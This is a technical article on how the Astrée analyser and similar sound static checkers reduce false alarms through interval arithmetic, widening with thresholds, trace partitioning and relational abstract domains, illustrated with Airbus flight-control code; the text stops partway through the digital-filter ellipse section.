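# Reducing false alarms in sound static analysers without losing soundness

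## Why a sound checker raises false alarms

A static analyser reads a program's source code and works out, without running it, what the program could do. Compilers use static analysers to look for ways to make code faster, and engineers use them to look for run-time errors, such as a division by zero, a read past the end of an array, or a result too large for the variable that has to hold it. Such an error usually produces an error message on a personal computer, but it can have much worse consequences in a vehicle. *Astrée* (Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded on its maiden flight in 1996.

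Testing catches many of these errors, but nobody can test every possible execution of a large program. An analyser can cover every execution at once, because it computes with descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. As a result, it sometimes warns about errors that cannot happen.

Two projects have spent years reducing false alarms. One is Astrée, an analyser for C programs. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, its developers started from scratch in Paris in November 2001 and two years later reached zero false alarms on Airbus flight-control code. The other is the compiler for the Rust programming language. Its developers have rebuilt part of it to reject fewer valid programs. Both teams had to do this without letting real errors through.

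### Soundness and precision

A checker is sound for a given kind of error if it never passes a program that contains an error of that kind. A flight-control program that provably never divides by zero may still steer the aircraft the wrong way. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Souyris and Delmas say of their own work at Airbus that proving avionics code has no run-time errors does not prove that the code is safe.

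Many popular analysers are unsound on purpose. Kästner and colleagues list the usual shortcuts, such as skipping code that is hard to analyse, ignoring some types of error, or working with a simplified version of the programming language. These tools find real bugs, but they cannot show that no bugs remain, because they may give no warnings for code that still contains errors.

A false alarm is a warning about an error that no real execution can produce. Some checkers accept or reject a program instead of issuing warnings, and their equivalent of a false alarm is a false rejection, in which the checker rejects a valid program. Rust's borrow checker, the part of the compiler that checks how a program uses references to data, produces false rejections. Precision means how few false alarms or false rejections a sound checker produces. Souyris and Delmas compare the precision of two analysers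 by running both on the same program and counting the alarms, and they define maximum precision as the point where every remaining alarm is true.

A checker can easily be sound if it warns about every line, or avoid false alarms if it never warns, but it would be useless either way.

### Why no checker has both on every program

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a particular run-time behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always finish with the right answer about whether it has that behaviour. A checker for such a behaviour that always finishes and never misses an error must therefore raise false alarms on some programs.

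The reason is easiest to see with division by zero. Suppose someone had a perfect checker, one that always finishes, never misses a division by zero and never raises a false alarm. Take any program P that contains no division, and add one line at its end that computes 1/0. The longer program divides by zero exactly when P finishes. The perfect checker would therefore settle, for every such P, whether P ever finishes, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can settle this for all programs. (Leaving out division does not make the problem easier, because a program can always divide by repeated subtraction.)

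In their lecture notes *Static Program Analysis*, Møller and Schwartzbach conclude that automatic reasoning about software generally has to approximate. An approximate checker can miss errors or raise false alarms. Cousot (2007), who co-founded the theory behind Astrée, tolerates only the false alarms. He always requires soundness, so undecidability forces him to give up completeness, the ability to recognise every correct program as correct.

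Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that is perfect on all programs, but it leaves open a sound checker with no false alarms on one particular program or a family of similar programs. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003), the main paper on Astrée's design, cites a theoretical result that for any finite class of programs, some kind of description exists that gives full precision. Most of the work on false alarms consists of searching for that description.

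Real computers have finite memory, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to them, and a checker could in principle try every state. In practice, there are too many states to try. A hundred 32-bit variables have 2^3200 possible combinations of values, and the flight-control program that Blanchet and colleagues analysed has about 10,000 global and static variables.

### Computing with intervals

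Abstract interpretation, developed by Patrick and Radhia Cousot in the 1970s, is the theory of analysing a program by computing with descriptions that cover all its possible values. The simplest useful description is an interval. The analyser might record that X lies in [0, 1], then update that interval one instruction at a time, so a single analysis covers X = 0.3, X = 0.7 and every other value in the range. Adding 2 turns [0, 1] into [2, 3]. Where two branches meet, the analyser takes an interval large enough to cover the results of both.

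The rule by which the analyser updates its description after an instruction is called a transfer function, and one condition on transfer functions carries the whole guarantee. Write γ(E) for the set of actual program states that a description E covers. For an instruction S, let S♯(E) be the description that the analyser produces after S. Blanchet and colleagues require that

{ S(ρ) : ρ ∈ γ(E) } ⊆ γ(S♯(E)).

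If an instruction starts in any state that the old description covers, it must end in a state that the new description covers. If this holds for each instruction, it holds for a sequence of any length, because every state that one instruction produces is covered by the description from which the next one starts. Loops need extra care because the analyser cannot follow them round for ever, but the final description must still cover every state that can occur.

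Suppose the program reaches the instruction Y := 1/X. The analyser raises an alarm if its interval for X contains zero. If the interval doesn't contain zero, no real execution can divide by zero at this point, because the interval contains every value X can really take. This guarantee doesn't depend on the interval's size, so an engineer can replace a transfer function with one that gives a smaller interval, as long as the smaller interval still covers every real result. If two sound methods give different intervals for X, the real values lie in both, so the analyser can keep only the overlap.

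Blanchet and colleagues show what there is to gain with a one-line example. The instruction is

X := X − 0.2 * X

and the analyser knows beforehand that X is in [0, 1]. The obvious method evaluates the right-hand side piece by piece:

- 0.2 * [0, 1] = [0, 0.2]
- [0, 1] − [0, 0.2] = [0 − 0.2, 1 − 0] = [−0.2, 1]

Each step is the best that interval arithmetic can do, but the result is still much too wide. The expression could equal −0.2 only if the X on the left of the minus sign were 0 and the X on the right were 1. This is impossible because they are the same X, but interval arithmetic does not track whether two operands are the same variable. If the analyser first simplifies the expression to 0.8 * X, interval arithmetic gives [0, 0.8], which is the true range.

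The difference determines whether the user sees a false alarm. Suppose the next instruction is Y := 1/(X + 0.1). If the analyser has the interval [−0.2, 1] for X, it computes [−0.1, 1.1] for the divisor. That interval contains zero, so the analyser warns of a division by zero that no execution can reach. If it has [0, 0.8] for X, it computes [0.1, 0.9] and gives no warning. A rule that produced the smaller interval [0, 0.7] for X would be unsound, because X can be 0.8.

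It is easy to cross that line by accident, and the simplification in the example comes close. In ordinary algebra X − 0.2X equals 0.8X, but a computer rounds after every operation, so simplifications like this can be badly wrong. Kästner and colleagues give a short C program that computes (x + a) − (x − a), which algebra simplifies to 2a. With a = 1 and x = 1125899973951488, the program prints 134217728 instead of 2, because x is midway between two neighbouring single-precision numbers, so x + 1 rounds up and x − 1 rounds down. An analyser that used the algebraic simplification would compute 2 and could then miss a real overflow later in the program.

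Astrée therefore adds an allowance for rounding at every operation, which makes the interval in the example very slightly wider than [0, 0.8]. It also evaluates the original expression first, and uses the simplified one only if that evaluation showed no possible error. Otherwise, a simplification could remove the step that overflows.

A sharper rule that meets the condition always keeps the guarantee, but it may not shorten the list of alarms. Souyris and Delmas note that the operators in Astrée are not monotonic, meaning that a smaller input description can occasionally produce a larger output description. They hardly ever saw this make a difference in practice, but because it can, engineers have to rerun the analysis to find out whether a sharper rule removes any alarms.

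### What false alarms cost

Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem in a large program, because there are so many operations to check. The Astrée team at École Normale Supérieure puts the typical false-alarm rate of general-purpose analysers at 10 to 20% of a program's basic C operations, and that of specialised ones at under 10%. On a program with 100,000 operations, 10 to 20% is 10,000 to 20,000 false alarms, and even 1% is 1,000. The team gives no measurements for the 10 to 20% figure, which describes competing analysers. The 2003 paper, from much the same group, gives a lower range of 5 to 15% for the run-time checks that an analyser typically fails to eliminate.

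Whether such a rate matters depends on what the analysis is for. If a compiler cannot prove an array access safe, it leaves a check in the code, and the program runs a little slower, but nobody has to review the case. In verification, a person has to review every case, and Blanchet and colleagues estimate that a 5% rate on a program of a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years of manual proof. They don't show their calculation, but a rough one gives a similar figure. If a program has 300,000 lines with one checkable operation each, a 5% rate produces 15,000 alarms. At half an hour per alarm, they would take 7,500 hours, or more than four years for one person.

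Kästner and colleagues report that engineers faced with lists like this often fixed only the definite errors, the ones the tool could show would happen, and left the rest uninspected. They had therefore proved nothing about the program, even though the analyser was sound. *AstréeA*, a paper about an offshoot of Astrée, reports that some people concluded that sound analysers are too imprecise to be useful for verification, a belief that the Airbus results later disproved.

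Souyris and Delmas argue that, cost aside, fewer false alarms make the proof itself safer. In principle, the proof that a program has no run-time errors is complete once a person has shown every alarm to be false. But the person has to reason backwards through the code from the suspect operation to decide whether any real sequence of events leads there, and people make mistakes at this. Each remaining alarm therefore replaces part of the machine proof with human judgement. Souyris and Delmas give no measured error rate for such reviews, so the size of the effect is unknown, though its direction is hard to dispute. Kästner and colleagues mention the further difficulty that false alarms can depend on one another.

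Wrongly dismissing one alarm can also hide more than one error. After an alarm for an error with unpredictable consequences, such as a write outside an array, Astrée continues with only the executions in which the error did not happen. Delmas and Souyris give an example in *Astrée*, a companion paper, with an array `t` of four elements, an index `i` somewhere in [0, 10] and a variable `x` equal to 1. The program writes to `t[i]` and then computes `1/x`. Astrée warns about the write but not about the division. Yet if `i` is larger than 3, the write can overwrite `x` with 0, and the division then fails. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses the warning about the write therefore also misses a division by zero for which Astrée raised no alarm. This is why Airbus investigates every alarm.

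### Three ways to get fewer alarms

Engineers can shorten the list of alarms by making the analyser more precise, supplying it with facts, or hiding some of the warnings. These methods affect the soundness guarantee very differently, but the alarm count does not show which one the engineers used.

The treatment of X − 0.2 * X is an example of computing more precisely. The guarantee holds without further conditions as long as the new rule covers every concrete result. Users can also help by giving hints about where the analyser should work harder, for example by treating the possible values of a variable one at a time. A bad hint wastes computing time but cannot make the result wrong, because the analyser still has to establish everything itself.

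Supplying facts is different, because the analyser uses them without proof. Kästner and colleagues describe a program that reads the position of a switch into a variable too small for an arbitrary integer, so Astrée warns of an overflow. The alarm is false because the switch has only eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, but the analyser cannot discover this from the source code, so the user has to state it. Delmas and Souyris similarly replaced the sine and cosine functions, for the analysis, with stand-ins that return an unknown number between −1 and 1.

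The analyser treats inputs of this kind as facts, so its guarantee holds only if they are true. The result becomes "this program has no run-time errors provided the switch never reads 8". If someone later fits a switch with more positions, the proof no longer applies, and the analyser will not warn of this. Astrée offers some protection. It warns when it can prove that a supplied fact is always false, and it lists all the assumptions in its report so that engineers can review them when conditions change. It also has a separate instruction, `assert`, for statements that the user wants checked rather than assumed. A reviewer who dismisses an alarm by hand also relies on an assumption, but it may not be written down.

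Hiding warnings gives up the soundness guarantee. Some tools report only the errors they rate most probable, which the team at École Normale Supérieure classes as a form of testing aimed at finding the most frequent bugs. A classifier that learns to guess which alarms are false also loses the guarantee, however good its guesses. If it removes 990 of 1,000 alarms, the remaining ten are quick to read, but the program may still crash because of an error among the 990. Ranking alarms does no harm if people read the whole list, but they usually rank alarms because they don't intend to read them all.

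## Tracing alarms to their cause and repairing the loop analysis

Before Astrée existed, Airbus tried a commercial general-purpose analyser on its control software. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues reported in *Design and Implementation of a Special-Purpose Static Program Analyzer* (2002) that the tool took too long and raised too many false alarms. They chose instead to specialise, making an analyser precise for one family of programs while keeping it sound for every program it accepts.

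Their family consists of periodic control programs, which all have the same shape:

```
set up the variables
repeat forever:
    read the inputs
    compute the outputs and the new internal state
    write the outputs
    wait for the next clock tick
```

Engineers draw the control system as a block diagram, and a tool turns the diagram into C code, with some handwritten pieces. The code avoids some features of the C language, including recursion (functions that call themselves) and requests for extra memory while the program runs. These limits made Astrée easier to design, and they don't make it unsound because it rejects programs with features it doesn't support.

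In this family of programs, the number of global variables grows in proportion to the program's length, and nearly all of them influence one another through the main loop, so the analyser's designers could not analyse a program in pieces. They also could not ask for changes to the code. They could not look at the block diagrams because, as Blanchet and colleagues explain in their 2003 paper, the rules separate design from verification to keep the program designers' unproved assumptions out of the proof.

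### The refinement cycle

The team started with 10,000 lines of avionics code. Laurent Mauborgne, one of Astrée's designers, dates the proof for this code to June 2002 in his lecture slides *ASTRÉE: Abstract Interpretation in Practice*. The team then moved on to the control program of the Airbus A340, which added large arrays, pointers, interpolation routines and much more complicated floating-point arithmetic.

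To improve the analyser, the designers needed alarms that they knew to be false. They chose a program from the family that had run for ten years without a run-time error, and presumed that every alarm on it was false. Ten years of use cover only some of the possible executions, so some of the alarms could have been real. But the designers used the presumption only to decide where to look, and no sound repair could have removed a real alarm.

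They then repeated the same steps many times. They ran the analyser, picked a few sample alarms, and traced each one back to where the analyser had lost precision. They changed the analyser, tried it on small examples, and reran it on the full program to check that some of the alarms had gone. An option that makes the analyser treat a chosen function as empty helped with the search. They had added it for system calls that don't affect the rest of the program, but found they could also use it to blank out parts of the program and see whether an alarm was still there.

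This way of working is practical only if each run is quick. The analyser spent much of its time merging descriptions where two branches of the program meet, although the branches usually differ in only a few variables. The designers stored the variables in a tree that lets the analyser skip everything the two branches share. This made the analysis of a 10,000-line example seven times faster.

To trace alarms back to their cause, the designers built a program slicer, a tool that extracts the parts of a program that can influence a chosen point. Its slices were far too large to be useful, because a slice contains most of the program when nearly everything depends on nearly everything else. Most of those dependencies were irrelevant to the alarm, since the analyser already had good bounds for the variables involved. The designers only needed to follow variables for which the analyser had too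 little information, such as a number that might be arbitrarily large. They planned a slicer that would do this but had not yet built it in 2003.

Blanchet and colleagues did not have to trace every alarm. They report that a single repair typically removed a few dozen false alarms, and sometimes hundreds. One reason is that the code generator builds its programs by reusing a few dozen short blocks, so if the analyser is imprecise on a block in one place, it is imprecise wherever that block appears. The other reason is that imprecision spreads. If the analyser loses all information about x, it also loses information about whatever the program computes from x, and each of those later computations can raise its own alarm.

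### Why an invariant is missing

An invariant is a statement that holds every time execution reaches a given point, such as "x is between 0 and 350". Each false alarm occurs because the analyser failed to find an invariant that would have ruled out the error. Blanchet and colleagues distinguish between missed invariants that the analyser could have expressed and those it could not.

If the abstract domain could have expressed the invariant, either a transfer function or the treatment of a loop was too coarse. The rule that gave too wide a range for X − 0.2 * X was a coarse transfer function, since the interval domain can express the right answer, [0, 0.8]. The designers fix this kind of problem by rewriting the transfer function. If a loop is the problem, they have to change how the analyser searches for the loop's invariant.

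If the analyser cannot express the invariant, neither repair helps, and the designers have to add a new abstract domain, a new kind of description for the analyser to compute with. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, by Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, gives certain digital filters as an example. A user can supply correct bounds for such a filter's output, but the analyser cannot show with intervals alone that the output stays within them from one iteration to the next.

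### Jumping to a bound that holds

An analyser cannot follow a loop forever, so it looks for a description of program states that meets two conditions. The description must cover every state in which the program enters the loop, and any iteration that starts in a covered state must also end in one. The description then covers the start of every iteration, however many there are.

Take a loop in which x starts at 0 and each iteration computes

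x := 0.9 * x + 35.

A sample control program from École Normale Supérieure uses the same assignment. The simplest method is to start with the interval [0, 0], work out what one iteration can produce, enlarge the interval to include it, and repeat. This gives [0, 35], [0, 66.5], [0, 94.85], then [0, 120.365]. The upper bound approaches 350 but in exact arithmetic never reaches it, so the method never finishes.

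The usual remedy is widening, a deliberate jump to a larger description. In its basic form, widening replaces any bound that is still changing by infinity. Here [0, 0] grows to [0, 35], so the analyser widens the interval to [0, ∞). This interval meets both conditions, so the result is sound. But if the program later computes x * x, the analyser has to warn of an overflow that cannot happen.

After widening, an analyser can make further passes to tighten the bounds, which is called narrowing. This doesn't help for our x, because 0.9 times infinity plus 35 is still infinity. Narrowing also failed in a case that surprised the designers, where a program counts events only when an input flag is on and resets its counter to 0 whenever the counter exceeds n. If the program counted on every iteration, narrowing would recover the bound n. But an iteration with the flag off skips the test and leaves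 the counter unchanged, so an infinite bound on the counter stays infinite.

The repair was widening with thresholds. The analyser has a finite list T of candidate bounds that ends in infinity, and it moves an unstable bound only as far as the next candidate. If an upper bound has grown to b, the new upper bound is

min { h ∈ T : h ≥ b }.

Lower bounds work the same way in the other direction. Suppose T contains the powers of ten. In our loop, the upper bound grows from 0 to 35, so the analyser tries 100. One iteration from x = 100 gives 0.9 * 100 + 35 = 125, which is outside [0, 100], so the analyser tries 1,000. One iteration from x = 1,000 gives 0.9 * 1,000 + 35 = 935, which is inside [0, 1,000]. The lower bound also holds, since x = 0 leads to 35. This proves that x never exceeds 1,000.

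The true limit is 350, so the bound is almost three times too large. This rarely matters when the aim is to rule out an overflow, because a single-precision number can be as large as about 3.4 × 10^38. Nor does anyone have to know the limit beforehand. For an assignment x := a * x + b with a between 0 and 1, a candidate M works if it is at least as large as the starting value of x and satisfies

a * M + |b| ≤ M, which means M ≥ |b| / (1 − a).

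In the example this is 35 / 0.1 = 350, and any candidate from there up will do.

Thresholds are hints, so a badly chosen list cannot make the analyser miss an error. *Why does ASTRÉE scale up?* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2009) describes how the designers later let Astrée guess some thresholds during the analysis. The guessing methods are sometimes wrong, but this is safe because the analyser still has to prove that a guessed bound holds.

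Trying thresholds adds passes, because the analyser must analyse the loop again after each one that fails, and the main loop contains most of the program. A list with wide gaps is faster but gives looser bounds. In 2003 the designers used a series in which each threshold was a fixed multiple of the one before. At first the choice of multiple hardly mattered. After they had removed many other causes of imprecision, they had to make the multiple smaller to eliminate some of the remaining false alarms.

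Rounding caused another problem. The analyser computes its bounds in floating-point arithmetic and always rounds outwards to stay sound. A candidate of exactly 350 could therefore fail the check, because the computed result might be slightly above 350. The designers solved this by enlarging each candidate by slightly more than the expected rounding error. The larger interval passes the check and is still sound because it contains the original.

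### Waiting before widening

Even with good thresholds, two variables that depend on each other can push each other's bounds up to infinity. Cousot and colleagues give an example in which X and Y start at 0. In some iterations the program computes X := Y + 2 and then Y := 0.99 * X + 3. In others it leaves X alone and only computes Y := 0.99 * X + 3. In real executions X never exceeds 500 and Y never exceeds 498. With powers of ten as thresholds, the upper bounds develop as follows:

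| Pass | X, widening every time | Y, widening every time | X, with delay | Y, with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,002 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,002 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 10,000 | finished | finished |

After the third pass, the bound of 1,000 for Y holds, because 0.99 * 1,002 + 3 is only 994.98. But X can now be 1,002, which is just over its own bound, so the analyser widens X to 10,000. Y can then reach 0.99 * 10,000 + 3 = 9,903, which exceeds its bound, so the analyser widens Y to 10,000. X can then exceed its bound again, and the cycle repeats with ever larger thresholds.

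The 2003 version of Astrée avoided this by skipping the widening whenever some variable had just become stable. In the fourth pass Y has just become stable, so the analyser lets X grow only as far as necessary, to 1,002. In the fifth pass neither bound moves, so the analysis of the loop ends. Skipping a widening is sound because the analyser still enlarges each interval to include every new value. But repeated skipping could keep the analysis from ever ending, so the designers added a rule that forces a widening after a while.

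This repair worked on small programs but failed on large ones. With thousands of variables, at least one settles in almost every pass, so the analyser rarely widened unless the extra rule forced it to. The designers later replaced the global rule with a separate counter for each piece of information. Each time a bound changes, its counter goes down by one, and the analyser widens that bound when the counter reaches zero. If the counters start at 2, the example takes seven passes instead of four and ends with the same bounds. The extra passes are worth it because an unrelated variable can no longer delay the widening of X.

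### Keeping cases apart

Thresholds and delays help when the analyser jumps too far. The analyser can also lose information when it merges different cases into one description. If a variable is in [1, 2] in one case and in [5, 6] in another, the smallest interval that covers both is [1, 6], which includes values such as 3 that never occur.

Control programs often run into this because they do part of their setting up in the first iteration of the main loop. A simplified version looks like this:

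```
y := 0; first := true
repeat forever:
    if first then { y := 5; first := false }
    else z := 1/y
```

The program never divides by zero, because y is 5 from the second iteration on. But the analyser looks for one description that covers the start of every iteration. In that description, `first` may be true or false and y is in [0, 5]. The description doesn't record how the two are related, so the analyser cannot rule out that `first` is false while y is still 0, and it warns about the division.

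Loop unrolling removes the alarm without changing the program. The analyser treats the first iteration separately and looks for an invariant only for the iterations after it, where `first` is false and y is exactly 5. This is sound because a loop does the same thing as one copy of its body followed by the rest of the loop. The user can choose which loops to unroll and how many iterations to separate, and each separated iteration adds another analysis of the loop body.

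Trace partitioning applies the same idea to branches. Normally the analyser merges its descriptions as soon as two branches meet. With trace partitioning, it analyses

`if (c) {S1} else {S2}; rest`

as if the program were

`if (c) {S1; rest} else {S2; rest}`.

It can also keep loop iterations apart after the loop has ended. In their 2002 paper, Blanchet and colleagues show why this matters with a routine that computes r from an input x by linear interpolation. A short loop finds out which piece of a curve x belongs to. The program then computes r = (x − t) * c + d, where t, c and d are constants for that piece:

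| Range of x | t | c | d | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below −10 | −10 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| −10 to 0 | −10 | 2 | −20 | −20 to 0 |
| 0 to 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 to 20 |
| 10 and above | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

So r is always between −20 and 20. Suppose the analyser has bounded x to [−100, 100] and merges the four cases before it computes r. It then uses t in [−10, 10], c in [0, 2] and d in [−20, 20], and gets [−240, 240] for r. This interval allows for impossible combinations, such as x = 100 with the slope of 2 that applies only between −10 and 10. If the analyser keeps the cases apart until it has computed r, it gets the four results in the table, and merging them gives exactly [−20, 20]. The analysis is still sound because every execution belongs to one of the cases.

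Partitioning can greatly increase the analyser's work. Each branch it keeps separate doubles the number of descriptions it must track, and keeping k iterations of a loop separate multiplies that number by k. An earlier attempt to split cases by the values of variables had failed for this reason. Cousot and colleagues show an example program on which Astrée runs out of memory when told to partition everything. The designers therefore made partitioning temporary. In 2003 they used it only in a few functions that the user selected, mainly ones that step through two related arrays together, and merged the cases when the function returned. Later versions run a preliminary analysis that chooses where to partition automatically.

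### From 1,200 alarms to none

The 2002 version of the analyser raised no false alarms on the 10,000-line program, which it analysed in under a minute. It raised 1,200 on the main program of 132,000 lines. By their 2003 paper, Blanchet and colleagues had reduced this to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program. At half an hour per alarm, reviewing them would take less than six hours instead of 600. The analysis took 1 hour 40 minutes and 550 MB of memory on an ordinary PC.

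The drop in alarms can't all be attributed to the loop repairs, because it also reflects better transfer functions and several new abstract domains. Blanchet and colleagues don't say how many alarms each repair removed. Such a count would be hard to interpret, because an alarm can have several causes and disappears only after all of them have been repaired.

In November 2003, Astrée proved automatically that the A340's primary flight-control software, a program of 132,000 lines, has no run-time errors. École Normale Supérieure reports that the analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes and 300 MB of memory on a 32-bit PC, or 50 minutes and 580 MB on a 64-bit one. The added precision had not made the analysis impractically slow. Cousot and colleagues note in *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* that a more precise domain sometimes saves time, usually because the analyser needs fewer passes to find an invariant.

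The designers had studied the program for over a year, so reaching zero alarms on it does not show how the analyser would do on a new one. In 2009, Cousot and colleagues reported that Astrée typically raised less than one alarm per 5,000 lines on programs from the family before anyone adjusted its settings. At that rate, it would raise at most 26 alarms on a program as long as the A340's.

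## Adding new kinds of invariant

Flight-control code depends on some invariants that intervals cannot express. For example, a counter may never exceed the number of clock ticks, or a division may happen only after an earlier test has succeeded. Blanchet and colleagues traced many false alarms on the Airbus code to missing invariants like these, and had to build new abstract domains to remove the alarms.

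A domain is a form of invariant with some numbers left blank, plus the rules the analyser uses to fill them in: transfer functions, a rule for merging branches and a widening. These rules must meet the same soundness condition as the rules for intervals. Each new domain also takes time and memory, and many otherwise suitable domains are too slow to use on a program with 10,000 global variables.

### Counting clock ticks

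Control programs often count external events:

```
count := 0
repeat forever:
    if event then count := count + 1
    wait for the next clock tick
```

Nothing in this loop limits the counter, so an interval analysis infers the range [0, ∞) and warns of an overflow. Counters like this caused a large share of the false alarms when the designers used intervals alone. But the program counts at most one event per tick, so the length of the flight limits the counter's value.

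The clock domain adds a hidden variable, `clock`, which goes up by 1 whenever the program waits for the next tick. For each variable x, the analyser keeps intervals for x, x − clock and x + clock, which adds only modest overhead compared with keeping one interval. In the example, count − clock starts at 0. Each iteration adds 0 or 1 to the counter and exactly 1 to the clock, so the difference never rises above 0 and the counter never exceeds the clock. The interval for x + clock similarly bounds variables that count down.

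To finish the proof, the analyser needs an upper limit on the clock, which the user has to supply. Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* (2010), use ten hours at 100 iterations per second, or 3.6 million ticks. A 32-bit counter can hold about 2.1 billion, so it cannot overflow in that time. But the analyser assumes this limit without checking it. If the computer ran for 249 days without a restart, a counter that went up on every tick would overflow, and the proof does not cover that case.

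Astrée's designers later used the same limit to bound slow rounding drift. Generated code sometimes divides a variable by a constant at the start of an iteration and multiplies it by the same constant at the end. In exact arithmetic this would change nothing, but with rounding the variable may grow a little each time. No fixed bound then holds for an unlimited number of iterations, but the analyser can bound the growth as a function of the number of ticks. If each iteration enlarges the variable by at most one part in ten million, 3.6 million iterations enlarge it by a factor of at most about 1.43, which is harmless.

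### Comparing two variables

The octagon domain compares program variables with one another instead of with a clock. Bertrane and colleagues illustrate it with a loop like this one, in which the analyser knows nothing about the two conditions p and q:

```
i := 0; x := 0
while i < 1000:
    if p then x := x + 1
    if q then x := 0
    i := i + 1
```

No test in the loop mentions x, so after widening, the analyser has the range [0, ∞) for x and cannot tighten it. The missing invariant is x ≤ i. It holds at the start, and each iteration preserves it by adding 1 to i and at most 1 to x. When the loop ends, i is 1,000, so x is at most 1,000.

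Octagons hold constraints of the form

±x ± y ≤ c,

which limit the sum or difference of two variables. (For two variables, such constraints enclose a shape with up to eight sides, hence the name.) With n variables, the domain needs memory proportional to n² and time proportional to n³ per operation, according to Miné, in *The Octagon Abstract Domain*. Most of the time goes into combining constraints. From x − y ≤ 3 and y − z ≤ 4 it follows that x − z ≤ 7, and the analyser has to look for such consequences through every possible middle variable. The older polyhedron domain allows any linear inequality, such as 2x + 3y − z ≤ 5, but its cost can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

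The designers found that octagons were enough for the Airbus code, even where the exact invariant is not an octagon constraint. One pattern that they met was

```
R := X − Z
L := X
if R > V then L := Z + V
```

Afterwards L is never larger than X. To prove this, the analyser would need Z + V < X, which involves three variables. But if V is known to be between 2 and 10, the analyser can record 2 ≤ L − Z ≤ 10 after the last assignment. Blanchet and colleagues report that this weaker kind of constraint was enough to rule out overflows in later operations on L.

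The rule for combining constraints is valid for real numbers but can fail for floating-point numbers because of rounding. The analyser therefore treats its constraints as statements about real numbers, and replaces each floating-point expression with an exact one plus an allowance for rounding error. For example, if X and Y are between −100 and 100, it treats the single-precision result of X + 2 * Y as the exact sum plus or minus about 0.00006.

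### Small groups of variables

A single octagon for 10,000 variables would take on the order of 10^12 steps per operation. The designers instead divided the variables into small packs, each with its own octagon. Before the analysis starts, Astrée looks at each block of source code (the part between curly brackets) and puts the variables that appear together in its linear assignments or tests into one pack. A variable can be in several packs or in none.

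On the A340 program this produced 2,600 octagons with an average of four variables each. At 4³ = 64 steps each, updating them all would take roughly 170,000 steps. The designers also tried larger packs that included variables from nested blocks, but these didn't make the analysis more precise.

Astrée reports which octagons improved the result, and only 400 of the 2,600 did. When the designers reran the analysis with just those 400, the time fell from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes and memory use fell from 550 MB to 150 MB.

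A list of packs is only a hint, so an old list is still safe to use after the program changes, though it may cause an extra false alarm. The designers could therefore update the list overnight with the full analysis and use the short list the next day.

### Conditions stored for later

Generated code often tests a condition, stores the answer in a true/false variable, does something else, and branches on the stored answer later. Bertrane and colleagues give this example:

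```
b := (x >= 6)
...
if b then y := 10 / (x − 4)
```

Suppose x is an integer between 0 and 100, and a program divides by x − 4 only when b is true. The division is safe, because b is true only if x is at least 6. But an interval analysis keeps separate facts about b and x. Branching on b doesn't narrow the range of x, so the analyser computes [−4, 96] for the divisor, which includes 0, and raises an alarm. Octagons don't help, because the truth of b has no linear relation to x.

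A decision tree holds a separate set of intervals for each combination of values of the Boolean variables. Here it records that x is in [6, 100] if b is true and in [0, 5] if b is false. At the division b is true, so the divisor is in [2, 96] and the alarm disappears. Unlike trace partitioning, which separates cases by the path the program took, a decision tree separates them by the current values of the Boolean variables, so it still works after the paths have merged.

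Each additional true/false variable can double the size of the tree, and the Airbus code has thousands of these variables, so the designers used packs again. Astrée provisionally groups a true/false variable with a numeric variable when an assignment to one depends on the other. It keeps the group only if the program later uses the numeric variable inside a branch that depends on the true/false variable.

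At first the designers tracked only direct copies from one true/false variable to another. No pack had more than four such variables, and the trees removed dozens of false alarms. Tracking more general expressions removed more alarms, but some packs then had up to 36 true/false variables, which could mean 2^36 (about 69 billion) cases, and the analysis became far too slow. The designers then limited each pack to three such variables, or at most eight cases, which they found fast and precise enough.

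### A filter that intervals cannot bound

After these additions, there were still stretches of code where the analyser had no information at all about some variables. The designers read them and found digital filters, short routines that smooth a stream of sensor readings by combining each new reading with earlier outputs. A typical one computes

```
X' := 1.5 * X − 0.7 * Y + t
Y := X
X := X'
```

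on every iteration. X is the latest output, Y is the output before that, and t is the new input, here between −1 and 1.

If X and Y start at 0, an interval analysis finds that X is at most 1 after one iteration, then 2.5, 5.45, 10.9 and 21.2, roughly doubling each time. Widening with thresholds doesn't help. For a candidate bound M to hold, the largest possible new output must not exceed M, so

1.5M + 0.7M + 1 ≤ M, or 2.2M + 1 ≤ M,

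and no positive M satisfies this. The analyser therefore ends with an infinite range for X. In reality, adding up the largest effect that every past input could have shows that X never exceeds about 9.3.

The interval calculation goes wrong because it allows X = M together with Y = −M, which would mean the output had swung from one extreme to the other in a single step. To exclude such pairs, the analyser needs a relation between X and Y. Octagons and polyhedra can relate them, but only with straight lines. In the 2006 version of *Static Analysis of Digital Filters*, Jérôme Feret, another of Astrée's designers, explains why straight lines are unlikely to work. Each iteration stretches the region of possible pairs (X, Y) in one direction, shrinks it in another and rotates it, so the corners of a polygon tend to end up outside the original polygon. A polygon with enough sides to follow a suitable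 ellipse closely would work, but finding it is as hard as finding the ellipse.

### An ellipse that holds

The right invariant for this filter has the form

X² − 1.5XY + 0.7Y² ≤ k.

Call the left-hand side Q. Suppose first that the input t is 0. The new pair of outputs is then (1.5X − 0.7Y, X), and multiplying out shows that the new value of Q is exactly 0.7 times the old one. An input between −1 and 1 can increase the square root of Q by at most 1, so

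√Q(new) ≤ √0.7 * √Q(old) + 1 ≈ 0.837 * √Q(old) + 1.

This has the same form as the loop x := 0.9 * x + 35, which an interval can bound. The limit on √Q is 1 / (1 − √0.7), or about 6.12, and squaring it gives k ≈ 37.5. So if Q is at most 37.5 before an iteration, it is still at most 37.5 afterwards.

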